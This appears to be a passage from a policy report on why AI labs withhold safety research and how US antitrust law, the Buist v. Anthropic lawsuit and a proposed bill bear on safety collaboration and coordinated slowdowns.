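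*On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts of publication practices at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs. In 2023 an Anthropic employee said the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it didn't publish everything. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers on generative AI. Former researchers there said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. That report was about AI research in general, so we can't tell from it how much safety work the embargo delayed.

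Most safety work that goes unpublished probably does so for mundane reasons. A good paper takes weeks to write, and a team that has made twenty small engineering improvements may not think any of them deserves one. Labs also withhold some results because publishing them would help people get around a model's safeguards. Some researchers also worry that future models will learn to misbehave if their training data describes models that misbehave.

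The essay also speculates about less innocent motives. A lab might want to be the only one that can sell a safe model or comply quickly with a future law. It might also hide a method that works but costs too much to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab doesn't use it. There is a little support for this from a former OpenAI policy researcher, who reported that it was much harder to publish work describing a problem without a solution.

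The evidence that companies hoard safety knowledge is better in the self-driving car industry. In April 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues published interviews with people who work in it about why companies rarely share crash data. Interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and one called the data "the new gold". Some also worried that the way a company collects and labels its data would reveal how its systems work. But a car company can't sell rides until it convinces regulators that its cars are safe, so safety data is worth more to it than to an AI lab that can release a model without that approval.

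Keeping safety research private wastes effort when several labs solve the same problem, and outsiders can't tell which problems still need work. It might have one benefit, because a lab that can't copy its rivals' safety work needs its own safety team, and that team may understand its methods better than one that copied them from a paper. But a lab in a hurry may go without a safety team.

### What labs could disclose without helping rivals

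Toner argued in her Senate testimony that labs could tell the public and the government much more without giving away valuable trade secrets. She wants labs to share test results, their models' intended goals, the reasoning behind safety decisions, and data on how far they have automated their own research. She also wants legal protection for employees who report dangers. None of this requires a lab to publish its model weights, training recipes or full datasets.

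Toner doesn't think everything should be public. Labs could share results on bioweapons or hacking only with the government, and let outside auditors examine sensitive evidence on site under a confidentiality agreement. She also points out that spies could already steal secrets from a lab's own computers, so the risk from disclosure is only what it adds to that existing risk.

Data on automated research is a hard test of this argument. The public has a strong interest in this data because AI that speeds up AI research could make the technology advance too fast for anyone to control. A lab could probably reveal that AI had doubled the speed of its research without explaining how. But to check that figure, an outsider would want to know which tasks the lab hands to AI agents, how it supervises them and how much computing power they use, all of which a competitor could copy.

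METR ran into this problem when Anthropic removed key evidence from the public version of METR's assessment. So Toner's conclusion seems right, but she seems too optimistic about the evidence for it. Her proposal for auditors partly solves the problem, since METR at least saw the evidence. Readers still can't tell whether a company removed a passage because it was useful to rivals or because it was embarrassing.

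### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the justification.

Sharing a safety method usually carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow down. Existing law applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses instead of triple that amount. These protections don't cover agreements that restrict output. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

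Labs' own lawyers seem more cautious. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He said members had been careful even about discussing how to identify distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it. In March 2025, four companies signed an agreement through the forum to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it doesn't appear to cover methods for making models safer.

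It's hard to know how much of this caution is about the law, because a lab that wants to keep a method to itself can use antitrust as a respectable excuse. Just Security's contributors, who helped shape a bill on the subject, acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also hold labs back.

The legal danger is greatest when labs agree to pause. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a lab may pause by itself, because there is no violation without an agreement. A formal pact could count as an illegal limit on output. If each lab instead signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who tested models and triggered pauses, the arrangement would be easier to defend but still risky. The notifications, checks and penalties that would let labs trust a pause would also be good evidence that they made an agreement.

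Labs could not count on safety as a defence either. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic AI risks, but a company would still face years of litigation before it knew.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

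The complaint relies on public statements. In an essay published on September 12, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down together and wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver. Leaders of the other three companies responded favourably that day. Sam Altman then said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver, and an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

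The plaintiffs still have to convince a court that these executives made an agreement and didn't just voice similar opinions. No court appears to have ruled on that yet. The case is about pace, not sharing safety methods, but it may make company lawyers nervous about both.

### Guidance or an exemption

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The agencies were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), but by early August they had issued no guidance specific to AI security. A company can ask either agency about a particular plan, though an answer often takes months. Private plaintiffs could still sue even if the agencies issued guidance, so guidance wouldn't have prevented the *Buist* case.

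In July 2026, two senators and two House members, from both parties, introduced a bill that could give stronger protection, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would give companies a defence in court if they shared information or help to deal with certain serious risks, including AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. It would also cover coordinated delays if the companies told the Justice Department first. To use this defence, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks.

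The bill would require companies to limit other uses of what they receive. That would be awkward for a method like RLHF, because a lab can hardly use it to make a model safer without also making the model a more useful product.

AI companies have also asked for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, and have met strong resistance. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many thought guidance would help. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition.

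Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring every lab to stop when its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. Labs that obeyed it wouldn't be conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. In June 2026 he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.
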